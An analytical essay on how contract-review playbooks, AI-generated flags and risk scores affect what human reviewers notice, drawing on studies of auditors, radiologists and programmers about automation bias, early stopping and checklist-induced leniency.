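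The 72-hour item supports the first part of his argument. One lawyer could defend it because European regulators generally start the retailer's own 72 hours when the supplier informs it, so the retailer can still report on time. Another could object that a supplier who knows on Monday and tells the retailer on Thursday has delayed unduly, and that the retailer's customers were exposed in the meantime. A pass beside "breach notification" does not show the reviewer either argument.

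His point about opacity is weaker here, since anyone who opens the file can read the item and change it. Anthropic has also tried to stop users from applying its defaults where they don't fit. The later plugin directs the model to check whether the playbook's terms are enforceable under the law governing the contract, and gives the example of non-compete clauses, which California does not enforce. How the model applies the text to a particular clause is still opaque.

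Paper checklists can also contain contestable readings of the rules, as can any partner's memory. Software differs mainly in its reach, because one vendor's reading can affect contracts at thousands of firms. Bamberger did not measure how often such readings were wrong, or whether companies without the software did better, so his paper shows how the problem can arise, but not how often it does.

Anthropic states that the checklist items in its plugins are aids to analysis and do not express the company's view of the law, and that the attorney is responsible for the legal positions taken. But somebody at the company chose the items, and a busy attorney may assume that this person had a legal reason for each one.

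### What gets onto the list and stays there

People who write checklists tend to favour items that are easy to test. A program can compare a liability cap with a number much more easily than it can work out what the cap covers. Language models have reduced the pressure to do so. The instructions for vendor agreements describe the amount as "the least important part of the cap" and tell the model to examine which losses the cap applies to, which fees it is based on and which claims fall outside it. A $100,000 cap does little to limit liability if the most likely claims are exempt from it.

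Firms also add items after failures. If the retailer lost its stock-control system in December, its law firm would probably add a maintenance criterion soon afterwards. This is a sensible way to learn, but these items cover only losses that somebody has already suffered and traced to a clause.

Fear of liability can discourage a firm from adding a criterion to its checklist, but it can also encourage the firm to add one. If the firm lists a criterion and then fails to apply it, a client who sues can use the checklist to show that the firm knew about the risk. But if the firm leaves the criterion out, the client can argue that a competent firm would have included it. Fear of being sued over an omission probably makes lists longer, and it gives people a reason to keep items that are no longer useful.

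The best experimental evidence is for the pressure to carry over last year's work, and it comes from auditing. Audit staff rate the risks in a client's accounts every year, often on workpapers that already contain last year's ratings. Bonner and Majors (2025), in *Mitigating Workpaper Default Effects that Impair Auditors' Risk Assessment Accuracy*, gave 111 audit staff facts about a client and asked them to rate 19 risk factors from 1 to 5. The staff came from several firms and had worked for 14 months on average. Since the previous year, eight of the risks had risen, six had fallen and five had stayed the same. Some staff received a form already filled in with last year's ratings and evidence, and others received a blank one, but everyone could open last year's workpaper in a separate file.

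Staff with prefilled forms recognised fewer of the 14 changes, but they were more accurate on the five risks that had not changed, because the old ratings were still correct. The researchers offer three explanations: people take a prefilled answer as a sign that the firm finds it acceptable, they expect to regret wrongly changing an answer more than wrongly keeping it, and keeping the old answer takes less effort. Further analysis gave some support to the first and third explanations but none to the second.

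The experiment also tested a remedy by having some staff read a message. It said that their firm's leaders wanted them to get the direction of each change right, without worrying about the exact number, and it explained the benefits. Among staff with prefilled forms, those who read the message did better than those who did not. Bonner and Majors conclude that the message removes the harm of prefilling. This conclusion is too strong because the test of whether the message narrowed the gap between the two kinds of form gave a one-sided p-value of 0.063, above the usual threshold of 0.05. In an earlier study, general reminders to be sceptical and not to rely on previous audits had not helped.

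The old content in this experiment was a set of answers, and the 19 questions were the same for everyone. The experiment is therefore most relevant to the positions in a playbook, such as 30 days or 72 hours, that a firm carries over from year to year. It did not test whether an old set of questions also stops people from adding new ones. The participants were junior staff doing the work themselves, and a partner reviewing a contract may be more willing to depart from an inherited position.

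One remedy for an inherited list is to tailor it to the client. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the audits of US public companies, recommends this for the questionnaires that auditors use to evaluate a company's internal controls. Murthy and Wheeler (2017), in *The Effects of Decision-Aid Design on Auditor Performance in Internal Control*, tested the idea with practising auditors. Each auditor received a questionnaire with either few or many irrelevant questions, shown either all together or one at a time.

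The irrelevant questions did not affect accuracy, which is somewhat reassuring for a firm with an overlong playbook, but the experiment varied only the number of irrelevant questions. Tailoring matters more to the retailer because it could add a missing question, and the study did not test the effect of adding one.

The order of presentation did matter. Auditors who saw one question at a time evaluated the controls more accurately, but they were less accurate about the control system's overall strength and what further testing it needed. An automated check also presents its results criterion by criterion. If lawyers respond in the same way, a partner could judge each of the twelve results well and still misjudge the contract. Lawyers may respond differently, though, because the auditors were answering a questionnaire themselves rather than reviewing results from software.

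### How well people notice what a list leaves out

Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein studied missing items directly in *Fault Trees* (1978). A fault tree is a branching diagram of the ways something can go wrong, which engineers use to analyse accidents. The researchers showed people a tree of reasons a car might fail to start. The full version had six main causes, including the battery, the fuel system and vandalism, and a seventh branch for "all other problems". People estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch.

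Other participants received a tree with three of the six causes removed. If they had noticed everything that was missing, they would have moved the removed causes' whole share to "all other problems", but they moved only a small part of it.

| Participants | Causes removed | "All other problems", full tree | "All other problems", shortened tree | Figure if they had noticed everything missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
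| Students | Starting system, ignition, vandalism | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students | Battery, fuel system, other engine faults | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Car mechanics | Starting system, ignition, vandalism | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The students whose list left out the starting system, ignition and vandalism accounted for about a sixth of what was missing, and the mechanics accounted for about two fifths. Expertise seems to have helped, but the mechanics still overlooked more than half, including causes they must have met regularly at work.

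The participants may have been less forgetful than the table suggests. Edward Hirt and John Castellan argued in *Probability and Category Redefinition in the Fault Tree Paradigm* (1988) that people stretch the remaining categories to include related causes. Someone who sees no branch for the starting system might reasonably count a bad electrical connection as a battery problem, which would move some of the missing share to the battery branch. This explanation is harder to apply to a contract check, because a pass on termination rights doesn't cover maintenance.

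The participants estimated frequencies from a diagram and had no car to inspect. A partner has the whole contract and her memory of the client's call, and either could remind her of something the list omits. Experiments in which reviewers had real work in front of them are better evidence of how often that happens. The fault-tree results are more relevant to the people who approve a playbook, since they also look at a list and judge whether it is complete.

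### Criteria that change during the review

Reading actual work can reveal criteria that nobody thought of in advance. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) describes this in a study of nine practitioners who built applications with language models. The researchers' tool, EvalGen, proposed criteria for a model's outputs and turned them into automated tests. The practitioners graded a sample of outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen chose the tests that best matched those grades.

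The practitioners kept changing their criteria as they graded. Some added a criterion after seeing a kind of error they had not expected, and some reinterpreted an existing one to fit what the model tended to produce. The researchers called this criteria drift. The problem is circular because people need criteria to grade outputs but have to grade outputs to find out what their criteria are.

The study was small, its participants were software practitioners, and much stronger models have since replaced the ones it used. A stronger model may propose a better first list, but it can't account for a preference its user has not yet formed. Later in 2024, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues compared criteria from subject experts, lay users and a language model in *Comparing Criteria Development Across Domain Experts, Lay Users, and Models*. They also asked people for criteria before and after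 seeing outputs, and found that the criteria changed. They recommended involving experts early and using lay users and models to complement them.

Changing a criterion partway through can be an improvement or a lapse. A partner who adds a maintenance item after reading three contracts has learned something from them. But if a partner decides after thirty contracts that 14 days to pay is fine because every supplier asks for it, they may have learned what the market is like or may just have got tired of arguing. In both cases, the firm has applied different lists to early and late contracts, and would need to recheck the early ones to treat its clients alike.

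### Who notices a missing item, and who can add it

The retailer probably won't read the playbook with its Christmas sales in mind. The supplier's lawyers may well notice that nobody has objected to the maintenance clause, but they have no reason to mention it. The partner could still catch the problem, but only if she reads beyond the report.

An agreement can reach signature without a lawyer reading it. Anthropic designed the later plugin's review of confidentiality agreements for people outside the legal team, and a green result means "route to signature". Anthropic describes every output as a draft for attorney review, but it also promotes this feature as a way for lawyers to read only the agreements that need it. If a company uses it that way, the last lawyer to consider the terms of an agreement rated green is the one who wrote the criteria for green before the agreement existed.

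A partner who notices a gap may be unable to close it. If the playbook belongs to the client's legal department, she can recommend a new criterion, but the client decides. If it belongs to her firm, a committee or knowledge team may control the text. In auditing, Bonner and Majors suggest that firms could let the lead partner on each audit choose whether to use prefilled workpapers, once staff have the instruction about direction. That would give the partner who signs some control over the form, but not over its questions.

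Anthropic's later plugin offers a more direct route. A law firm with several clients can turn on separate files for each matter, and the model reads the relevant file, including any exceptions to the playbook, before it reviews a contract. The retailer's partner could write in that file that the system must stay available in November and December. She could do this in a minute without anyone's approval, if her firm has turned the feature on and she remembers the call before the check runs.

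## How flags redirect a reviewer's attention

The partner's line about November and December helps only if she writes it before the check runs. She has an hour to review a forty-page draft. If she forgets to write the line first, the report's two flags, on the payment term and data protection, will probably change how she reads the draft. The experiments that suggest how her reading would change involved programmers, radiologists and members of the public, so the findings from each need to be adapted to her situation.

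### Three ways a flag can change a review

A flag draws a reviewer's attention because it gives her a place to start. Without flags, a partner reviewing a contract might begin at page 1 or with the clauses that usually cause trouble. If the payment clause is flagged, she starts there, follows it back to the definitions and compares it with the playbook. If she has only an hour, this leaves less time for the pages without flags, even though she never decided to read them less carefully.

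Finding one error can also lead a reviewer to stop searching too early. She can't be certain that a long document has no errors left, so she has to decide at some point that she has looked enough. The partner has corrected the payment term and has something to show for her time, so she may stop sooner than if she had found nothing. Psychologists call the errors that people overlook after a first find "subsequent search misses", known earlier in radiology as "satisfaction of search".

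A score can change how much weight a reviewer gives a risk, even if she reads every page with equal care. Suppose the report rates the data protection risk at 8 out of 10 and doesn't rate the risk of losing the system at Christmas. The rated risk is easier to compare across contracts, quote in an email and defend later. The partner may then give way on maintenance to win a point on data protection, even though she would have put maintenance first without the score.

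Researchers need different measurements to detect these effects. An eye tracker can record where a reviewer looked and when she stopped, but not how she weighed what she read. A count of the errors she found can't show whether she missed the others by stopping early or by reading too fast.

### Where radiologists look when software marks a region

The most direct evidence on gaze comes from radiology. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, July 2025) tracked the eyes of 12 breast screening radiologists with a median of 12 years' experience. Each read the mammograms of 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer, both unaided and with a commercial AI system that scored suspicious regions from 1 to 100.

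| Average per examination | Unaided | With AI | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing) | 0.93 | 0.97 | below 0.001 |
| Share of the breast area the radiologist looked at | 11.1% | 9.5% | 0.004 |
| Time spent looking at the tumour region | 4.4 seconds | 5.4 seconds | 0.006 |
| Time before first looking at the tumour region | 3.4 seconds | 3.8 seconds | 0.13 |
| Total reading time | 29.4 seconds | 30.8 seconds | 0.33 |

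The radiologists took about as long as before, but they spent more of that time on the tumour and looked at about a seventh less of the breast. The coverage figures are shares of area, although Diagnostic Imaging (2025) reported them as time. They count only the area close to where the gaze rested. Radiologists also notice things in their peripheral vision, so the other 90% did not go unseen.

The radiologists did not look at the tumour any sooner with AI. The marks seem to have held their attention on a region more than they drew attention to it. One possible reason is that the marks appeared only after the radiologist switched them on, and by then she had often already looked at the tumour.

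Marks can lead people to look at more of an image. Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, had three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays with and without boxes around possible tumours. The researchers had placed the boxes themselves but presented them as AI output. On the 96 images where a box correctly marked a lesion, showing the box led the radiologists to look at the lesion 1.3 seconds sooner, but they also spent 4.9 seconds longer on the image and looked at 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs.

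All three radiologists read the images with boxes first, so some of the extra time may be due to less practice. If the result holds, a flag may take attention from the rest of the work mainly when the reviewer's total time stays the same, as it nearly did in Gommers's study. A partner who bills by the hour may respond to a report by reading for longer, which a partner on a fixed fee probably can't do.

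The same experiment shows how an average can hide differences between reviewers. On 12 images that contained a lesion, no box appeared. One radiologist had found 8 of these lesions unaided but found only 2 with the boxes switched on, while the other two radiologists did slightly better with them on.

### What programmers report after reading a model's review

Software review is closer to the partner's work because the reviewer reads text and the tool attaches comments to particular places in it. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) reports the most relevant experiment. The 29 developers who took part had an average of 11 years' programming experience, and all but one were working professionally at the time.

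The researchers planted 48 issues in 12 short programs. Some were matters of style and structure, such as duplicated code, and others were errors, such as using base 8 in a program meant to convert numbers to base 16. The developers reviewed the programs in three conditions. In the first, they worked unaided. In the second, they started from a review by ChatGPT (GPT-4) and could keep, edit or delete its comments. In the third, they started from a review that named every planted issue. They believed this review was automatic, but the researchers had written it and asked ChatGPT to rephrase it. The researchers analysed 72 reviews, 24 from each condition.

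| | Unaided | With ChatGPT's review | With a review naming every planted issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the final review, average | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted issues found | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | Usually 100% |
| Different lines that the reviewers, taken together, commented on | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Total time, average | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Confidence out of 5, average | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

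The developers kept most of the issues in ChatGPT's reviews. Tufano and colleagues report that developers kept 89% on average, but also that they kept an average of 7.1 issues out of 8.8, which is 81%. Both figures can be right if the 89% is an average of each review's percentage, since developers may have deleted a larger share of the issues from longer reviews.

Individual developers commented on about as many lines with ChatGPT's review as without it, but with it they tended to comment on the same lines as one another. On one Java program, three unaided reviewers found eight issues in places that only one of them mentioned, while three reviewers who started from ChatGPT's comments found only three such issues. If an associate and a partner at a firm both start from the same report, the partner's review adds less to the associate's than if they had read the draft separately.

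ChatGPT's review helped the developers list more issues, but not more of the planted ones. Two outside developers rated the severity of the issues from 1 to 3. On average, they gave the planted issues 2.2, the additional issues from unaided reviewers 1.8 and ChatGPT's additional issues 1.6. The researchers conclude that the automated review increased the number of minor findings but not the number of serious ones.

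The median of 50% is low given that ChatGPT's reviews already contained 42% of the planted issues on average. If the developers had kept those issues and searched as well as the unaided reviewers, and the two searches had been independent, they would have found roughly 71%. The developers may have searched less after reading the comments, which is how the researchers interpret the result, but ChatGPT may also have found the easy issues that the developers would have found anyway. The experiment does not show how much each explanation contributed.

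The experiment recorded where developers commented but didn't track where they looked. The programs had at most 528 lines, and the researchers warn that 24 reviews per condition may be too few to detect some effects. The differences in time were not statistically significant, so the experiment provides no evidence that the tool saved time and doesn't establish that it added any.

Automated flags could plausibly make a review take longer, because a partner who must confirm that each flag is right has more to read, at least at first. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports a similar problem at Meta with AI-written corrections to code. Reviewers who saw a suggested correction felt responsible for checking it along with the original code, and reviews took longer. The slowdown disappeared when Meta collapsed the suggestions for reviewers and showed them in full only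 to the person who had written the code.

Models have improved a lot since GPT-4, but nobody seems to have published a direct replication of Tufano's experiment with a newer one. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) still relies on that experiment when it warns against trusting automated reviews too much, and *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) describes studies of AI-written comments as limited. When the review in the experiment named every planted issue, the developers kept practically all of its comments and found nearly all the issues. A more accurate tool would therefore probably have removed the experiment's main disappointment, although the developers given this complete review still saved no time.

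The high share of comments that developers kept may not carry over to ordinary work. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes? (2025)* examined AI review tools on GitHub, a website where programmers share and review code. People changed their code in response to 60% of valid comments from human reviewers, but only 0.9% to 19.2% of valid comments from AI tools, depending on the tool. Keeping a comment in a review takes no effort, while acting on one does, which may explain much of the gap between the share of AI comments kept and the share acted on. Comments attached to a specific piece of code were more likely to lead to a change than general ones. A flag that points to clause 14.2 may therefore have more effect on a lawyer than a remark that the contract favours the supplier, even if the remark is more important.

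### Wrong marks and early stopping

Researchers can separate early stopping from other effects in a laboratory because they know exactly what there is to find. In *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024) asked participants, most recruited online, to find a letter T among L's. Each display had twelve faint, rotated letters on a background that resembled breast tissue, and a third of the displays contained a T. For some participants, a red circle often surrounded one of the letters.

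The circles marked the T in 75% of the displays that had one for one group, and in only 25% for another. In the remaining displays with a T, the circle surrounded an L instead. The researchers didn't tell either group how accurate the circles were. They analysed the results of 163 people.

| | No circles | Unreliable circles | Reliable circles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the T, all displays that had one | 63% | 67% | 78% |
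| Found the T when the circle marked it | – | 84% | 89% |
| Found the T when the circle marked another letter | – | 62% | 42% |
| Time taken to answer correctly that there was no T, with a circle on screen | 4.4 seconds (no circle) | 4.5 seconds | 3.3 seconds |

The reliable circles helped overall, but when they were wrong, people found the T much less often than those who had no help. The unreliable circles didn't cause this harm, apparently because people kept searching after checking the marked letter.

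People with reliable circles also searched for less time when the display had no circle, taking 3.5 seconds to answer correctly that there was no T. They had become quicker in general, and a circle made them slightly quicker still. Nobody found a target in the displays where the circle was wrong, so a flag can apparently shorten a search even when the searcher finds no target.

It was partly sensible for people with reliable circles to search less, because they had less reason to keep looking. Based on the frequencies in the design, when a circle marked the wrong letter, a T was still present elsewhere in 20% of displays if the circles were reliable and 43% if they were unreliable. Moher and colleagues give lower figures, 12.5% and 37.5%, which are shares of all displays with circles. But the extra search would have taken only a second or so, and for a partner it would have cost far less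 than a claim from her client.

An earlier experiment by Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012), which Moher and colleagues summarise, found a different pattern. When marks appeared, people looked at less of the display, and they missed more targets when a mark was in the wrong place, but they did not answer noticeably faster. This suggests that flags could narrow what a firm's reviewers look at without shortening their reviews.

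Letter searches require no expertise, have very little at stake and contain at most one target, whereas a contract can contain both a wrong payment term and a bad maintenance clause. Evidence from trained professionals is therefore important. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) reports an eye-tracking study of ten readers in the British breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 cases unaided and, six weeks later, the same cases with an AI product called Lunit.

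In the 14 cases where the AI had missed the cancer, the median reader found 71% of the cancers unaided but only 39% with the AI. With the AI, the readers' eyes also settled on the images slightly less often, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47. This drop of about 6% seems too small to explain why they found so many fewer cancers. They may have looked at some of the tumours and dismissed them because the software had not marked them, so reviewers can miss a problem by misjudging what they see as well as by failing to look at it.

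The researchers chose cases that the AI would often get wrong, and it missed 14 of 40 cancers. The result therefore measures what happens when a tool fails, not how often such failures would harm patients. The readers handled false alarms better. On 14 cases where the AI marked something harmless, they correctly judged 39%, up from 21% unaided, although the aided reading was their second look at the cases. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the researchers as saying that correct marks did not change how readers looked at the images. Gommers and her colleagues, by contrast, found that radiologists spent longer on the tumour with AI.

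For the partner, the nearest equivalent is a contract with a serious clause that her usually reliable tool did not flag. These experiments suggest that she may be worse at finding that clause than if the firm had never bought the tool, even if she finds more errors over the year. The experiments did not test how much a pass beside a criterion adds to this effect, because none of the images labelled an area as safe.

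### Scored factors and unscored ones

Risk scores raise a different problem because they can change decisions without hiding any information. A judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial must weigh the risk that he will not return to court against the harm of jailing someone who has not been convicted. Software can give her a number for the risk but does not give her one for the harm.

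Ben Green and Yiling Chen tested the effect of such scores in *Algorithmic risk assessments can alter human decision-making processes in high-stakes government contexts* (2021). More than 2,000 members of the public made simulated decisions about pretrial release and government loans, some with a risk score and some without. The score made people's estimates of risk more accurate, but it also changed how much the risk they perceived affected their decisions. People who saw the score were more sensitive to increases in risk when deciding on release, and more cautious overall when deciding on loans.

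Reviewers can reasonably give a risk more weight if its score shows that it is larger than they thought, but not merely because software has measured it. For example, a contract tool might rate liability, data protection and payment but not the client's dependence on the system in December. Even if each rating is accurate, the partner might then negotiate the wrong points.

Green and Chen's participants were not officials and had no real defendants in front of them, so their result applies only tentatively to a partner. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) analysed early data from a trial in which a real judge received pretrial risk scores in some cases but not others. The scores made little overall difference to the judge's decisions. Experienced professionals may have settled views about what matters and use a score only at the margin, or this judge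 may not have trusted the scores.

Experience only partly protected radiologists from being misled when software suggested an overall rating. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

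A suggested rating for a whole mammogram is more like a "low risk" label on a whole contract than like scores for separate clauses. Such a rating or label replaces the reviewer's conclusion, whereas a score for one factor affects how she reaches it. The score's influence is probably harder for her to notice because she still makes the final decision herself.

### Comments that remind reviewers what to look for

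The effects described so far that a flag has beyond the marked item are mostly harmful, but a reviewer can also learn from a flag what to look for elsewhere. If the tool flags one notice period in the contract as too long, the partner may think to check the others and find the twelve-month notice period for hosting.

Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020), in *Primers or Reminders?*, tested whether an existing comment redirects a reviewer's attention. They recruited 85 developers, most with at least three years of professional experience. Each reviewed a short code change that contained three bugs, two of one type and one of another. Half saw a comment, apparently from an earlier reviewer, that pointed out one of the two bugs of the same type. The researchers expected these developers to find the second bug of that type more often, but to miss the third bug because the comment had distracted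 them.

| What the visible comment was about | Found the matching bug: with comment / without | Found the different bug: with comment / without |
|---|---|---|
| A missing value passed into the program, which developers rarely check for | 13 of 21 / 2 of 17 | 14 of 21 / 14 of 17 |
| An error in an unusual case, which developers normally look for | 10 of 22 / 8 of 25 | 13 of 22 / 16 of 25 |

The comment about missing values reminded developers of a kind of bug that most would otherwise have ignored. Of those who had the comment, 62% found the second example, compared with 12% of those who had no comment. A comment about a more familiar type of bug made no significant difference.

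The researchers found no significant loss on the other bugs and concluded that existing comments help reviewers without distracting them. The claim that comments help is well supported, but the claim that they don't distract is less certain because the groups were small. Among developers who saw the comment about missing values, 67% found the different kind of bug, compared with 82% of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance, but it could also be a real loss that 38 people were too few to confirm.

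A single comment from a colleague is also a weaker influence than a page of software results, because it doesn't suggest that someone has already checked everything else. Tufano's developers received almost nine issues on average, so they had less to add and more to read. The two experiments are compatible if a few flags work as reminders while many flags take up most of the reviewer's attention, but nobody has tested that directly with the same people and the same work.

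For a law firm, Spadini's result supports flagging unusual problems more than familiar ones. A partner does not need a reminder to check the liability cap, but she may well need one to check whether a schedule contradicts the main contract.

### The case for concentrating on flagged pages

If the flags are good, a reviewer should spend more time on the flagged parts of a document and less on the rest. Gommers and her colleagues interpret their result this way and call the radiologists' search more efficient. In the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), Gommers said that low scores probably reassured radiologists and let them move faster through clearly normal cases. She added that overreliance on a wrong suggestion could lead to a missed cancer, but considered this risk relatively low because AI often performs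 as well as radiologists.

Some developers now build tools to direct reviewers' attention. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) describes one called Spotlight, which directs reviewers to particular regions within files of AI-written code, based on the kinds of concerns that human reviewers have acted on. AI can write code faster than people can read it, so reviewers often have to skip some of it, and a sensible guide may help them choose what to skip better than they would when tired.

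In a hypothetical case, a reviewer has 60 minutes to check 40 pages that contain four errors. If she spends t minutes on a page, her chance of finding an error there is 1 − e^(−t/2), where e is about 2.718. The first minute gives her a 39% chance and the second adds 24 percentage points, so each extra minute on a page helps less than the one before.

A reviewer who has an hour to read 40 pages spends 1.5 minutes on each if she reads evenly. If software flags 8 of the pages and she gives them half her time, she has 3.75 minutes for each flagged page and just under one minute for each of the others.

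| | Even reading | Half the time on the 8 flagged pages |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding an error on a flagged page | 53% | 85% |
| Chance of finding an error on an unflagged page | 53% | 37% |
| Errors found, on average, if two of the four are on flagged pages | 2.11 | 2.44 |
| Errors found, on average, if only one is on a flagged page | 2.11 | 1.97 |

Spending half the hour on the flagged pages helps when they contain two of the errors and hurts when they contain one. It makes no difference when the flagged pages, a fifth of the document, contain about a third of the errors, so flags that are only slightly better than chance do not justify spending that much time on them. The best plan gives the flagged pages about 16 minutes if they contain one error and almost exactly 30 if they contain two.

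The effects of stopping early could support either side of the argument. Suppose two errors are on flagged pages and the reviewer spends 15 minutes less on the unflagged ones. She still finds 2.11 errors on average in 45 minutes, as many as a reviewer who spreads her time evenly across all the pages finds in an hour. But she now has only a 21% chance of finding each error on an unflagged page. Whether this is efficient depends on what those errors are.

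The table counts all errors equally, and Tufano's experiment is a reason not to. If the flags mostly concern minor points, a reviewer can find more errors and still send out a worse contract. If the flagged pages contain two errors, concentrating on those pages stops being worthwhile once a missed error elsewhere costs a little over twice as much as one missed there. The retailer would probably lose far more from five days without its system in December than from paying an invoice 16 days early.

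The illustration also assumes that a reviewer can find each error by reading one page for long enough, but in a contract she often has to compare pages. The hosting schedule looks harmless until she remembers the 90-day notice period in the main agreement, and another three minutes on the payment clause won't help her see the conflict. A lawyer who reads the unflagged pages quickly may therefore miss more errors than the formula suggests.

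Another reason Gommers's defence of concentrated search is stronger for mammograms than for contracts is that her software and her radiologists were looking for the same thing. A playbook tool checks for twelve things, but the partner has to decide whether the contract suits the client. A firm could test how well its flags guide that decision by having lawyers read a sample of past contracts in full, without the report, and counting how many of the serious errors were on flagged pages.

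## What happens to errors the checklist does not cover

Suppose the check on the retailer's contract had returned twelve correct passes and no flags. The partner could still let the maintenance clause through in two ways. She might skim page 31 because the report flagged nothing there. Or she might read the clause, notice that five days is a long time to be without the system, and leave it alone because she assumes that a contract that passed twelve checks is probably sound here too.

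In the first case, she searches less for problems the list doesn't mention. In the second, she sees such a problem but judges it more leniently. Making her read every page would help in the first case but do little in the second, so it matters which one the evidence supports. The auditors and pilots in the studies below had actual work to examine, unlike the participants in the fault-tree experiments.

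### Searching less for unlisted problems

Computerised checklists differ in how much freedom they give the user. One contract tool might show the twelve criteria one at a time and make the partner confirm each before moving on, while another might show the results in a side panel and let her scroll through the contract freely. Seow (2011), in *The effects of decision aid structural restrictiveness on decision-making outcomes*, compared a more restrictive computer aid with a less restrictive one in an experiment on internal control. The more restrictive aid made people less able to identify problems it had not prompted them to consider.

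The proposed reason is that a restrictive aid makes people adapt how they decide to the program. A lawyer who normally starts from the client's business and works towards the clauses could not do this if the software led her from criterion to criterion. The finding comes from comparing two aids, so it is better evidence about how to build a tool than about whether to use one. Checklists do help with the items they include. *Disclosure Checklists and Bias in Audit Judgments* (van Rinsum, Maas and Stolker, 2013) summarises an experiment in which auditors who used an internal control questionnaire identified more weaknesses than auditors who worked without one.

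Fraud is harder for a checklist to catch, because the people committing it try to look normal and may know what auditors check. Auditors call the warning signs "red flags", but these are not generated by software. In 1989, Pincus published an early experiment on questionnaires about these signs. According to van Rinsum and colleagues, auditors who had to complete the questionnaire were less likely to identify a fraud case correctly. Moyes (2007), in *The Differences In Perceived Level Of Fraud-Detecting Effectiveness*, reports that about half of Pincus's respondents said they used red flags, and that only the users thought them very effective. A firm therefore shouldn't take its reviewers' confidence in a list as evidence that the list works.

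Asare and Wright (2004), in *The Effectiveness of Alternative Risk Assessment and Program Planning Tools*, gave 69 auditors the facts of a real fraud from a US Securities and Exchange Commission enforcement case. Some auditors used a standard risk checklist, organised by the categories in the American auditing standard of the time, and others had none. Those with the checklist rated the risk of fraud lower, which was the worse assessment because fraud had occurred.

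The auditors also planned their audit work, some with a standard programme of procedures and some from scratch, and the plans were judged against a benchmark that a panel of experts had approved. Auditors with the standard programme designed a less effective response to the fraud and were no more willing to consult a fraud specialist. Auditors who rated the risk higher did not plan better procedures, but they were more willing to consult a specialist. A checklist that lowers the rating may therefore make the audit team less likely to seek a second opinion. A partner who has rated the retailer's contract low risk is similarly unlikely to ask a colleague who handles outsourcing disputes.

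Neither fraud experiment shows directly that auditors stopped looking for unlisted signs. A long list can also lower an auditor's rating of fraud risk because the absent signs outnumber the present ones. In a 1986 study that Moyes describes, audit partners considered only about a third of red flags to be significant predictors of fraud. An auditor who works through a list of mostly weak signs will probably find most of them absent, and may feel reassured even though she has noticed the two that matter. Testing only a case where fraud occurred is also a problem, because a checklist that lowers every rating will look harmful in that case but helpful in one without fraud. A 1997 experiment that van Rinsum and colleagues cite included both kinds of case. Auditors with a checklist were no better than those without one at assessing the probability of fraud, while auditors with a more advanced expert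 system were better at distinguishing cases with fraud from those without it.

These results support a limited version of the first claim. A list can make people worse at finding what it omits, particularly when the tool controls how they work. The size of the loss is unclear, and some of it may come from people misjudging signs they saw.

### Judging more leniently after completing a list

The experiment by van Rinsum and colleagues tests the second claim, because the auditors were shown the doubtful accounting and only had to say how acceptable it was. The participants were 55 auditors from two Dutch offices of a Big Four accounting firm. They had five years of audit experience on average, and 11 were managers, directors or partners. The task took about 25 minutes.

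Each auditor read two cases about an invented company. In the first, the company owned a patent that had lost value. Without a write-down, its accounts would have shown the patent at €12 million. The company could have sold it for €11 million after costs, while keeping it would have brought in an estimated €9 million. International accounting standards generally call for the higher figure, but management chose the lower one, saying it had contracts to fulfil and did not intend to sell. This increased the year's loss on the patent from €1 million to €3 million. Managers had already missed their bonus for the year, and a larger loss now would make later profits look better.

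In the second case, the company was in danger of breaching the terms of a bank loan. It was two years into building an airport terminal and had reported no profit on the project because it could not estimate the outcome reliably. In the third year, management decided it could. It kept the original cost estimate of €100 million even though early costs had run over, which allowed it to report €33.75 million of revenue against €22.5 million of costs.

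Half of the auditors first completed a disclosure checklist, with 14 items for the patent and 11 for the terminal. The researchers took the items from a list that auditors use in practice. The items covered whether the accounts disclosed details such as the amount of the loss or the method for measuring progress, but not whether the amount or method was right. The accounts disclosed everything relevant, so an auditor who completed the checklist correctly learned only that nothing was missing.

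The researchers also varied who had hired the auditor. Some of the participating auditors read that it was the company's management, and others that it was an independent audit committee, a group of supervisory board members who oversee the accounts. The participants then rated each treatment from 0 (fully unacceptable) to 10 (fully acceptable).

| Average rating | No checklist | With checklist | Difference |
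|---|---|---|---|
| Patent, hired by management | 3.77 | 6.93 | +3.16 |
| Patent, hired by audit committee | 4.67 | 5.46 | +0.79 |
| Terminal, hired by management | 3.69 | 6.57 | +2.88 |
| Terminal, hired by audit committee | 4.67 | 4.92 | +0.25 |

Across both cases, use of the checklist accounted for about 30% of the variation in ratings that the other factors left unexplained (partial eta squared = 0.296, p < 0.001), a large effect for a list with no information about the question. Which client had hired the auditor made almost no difference by itself, but the interaction between client and checklist accounted for 17% on the same measure (p = 0.012).

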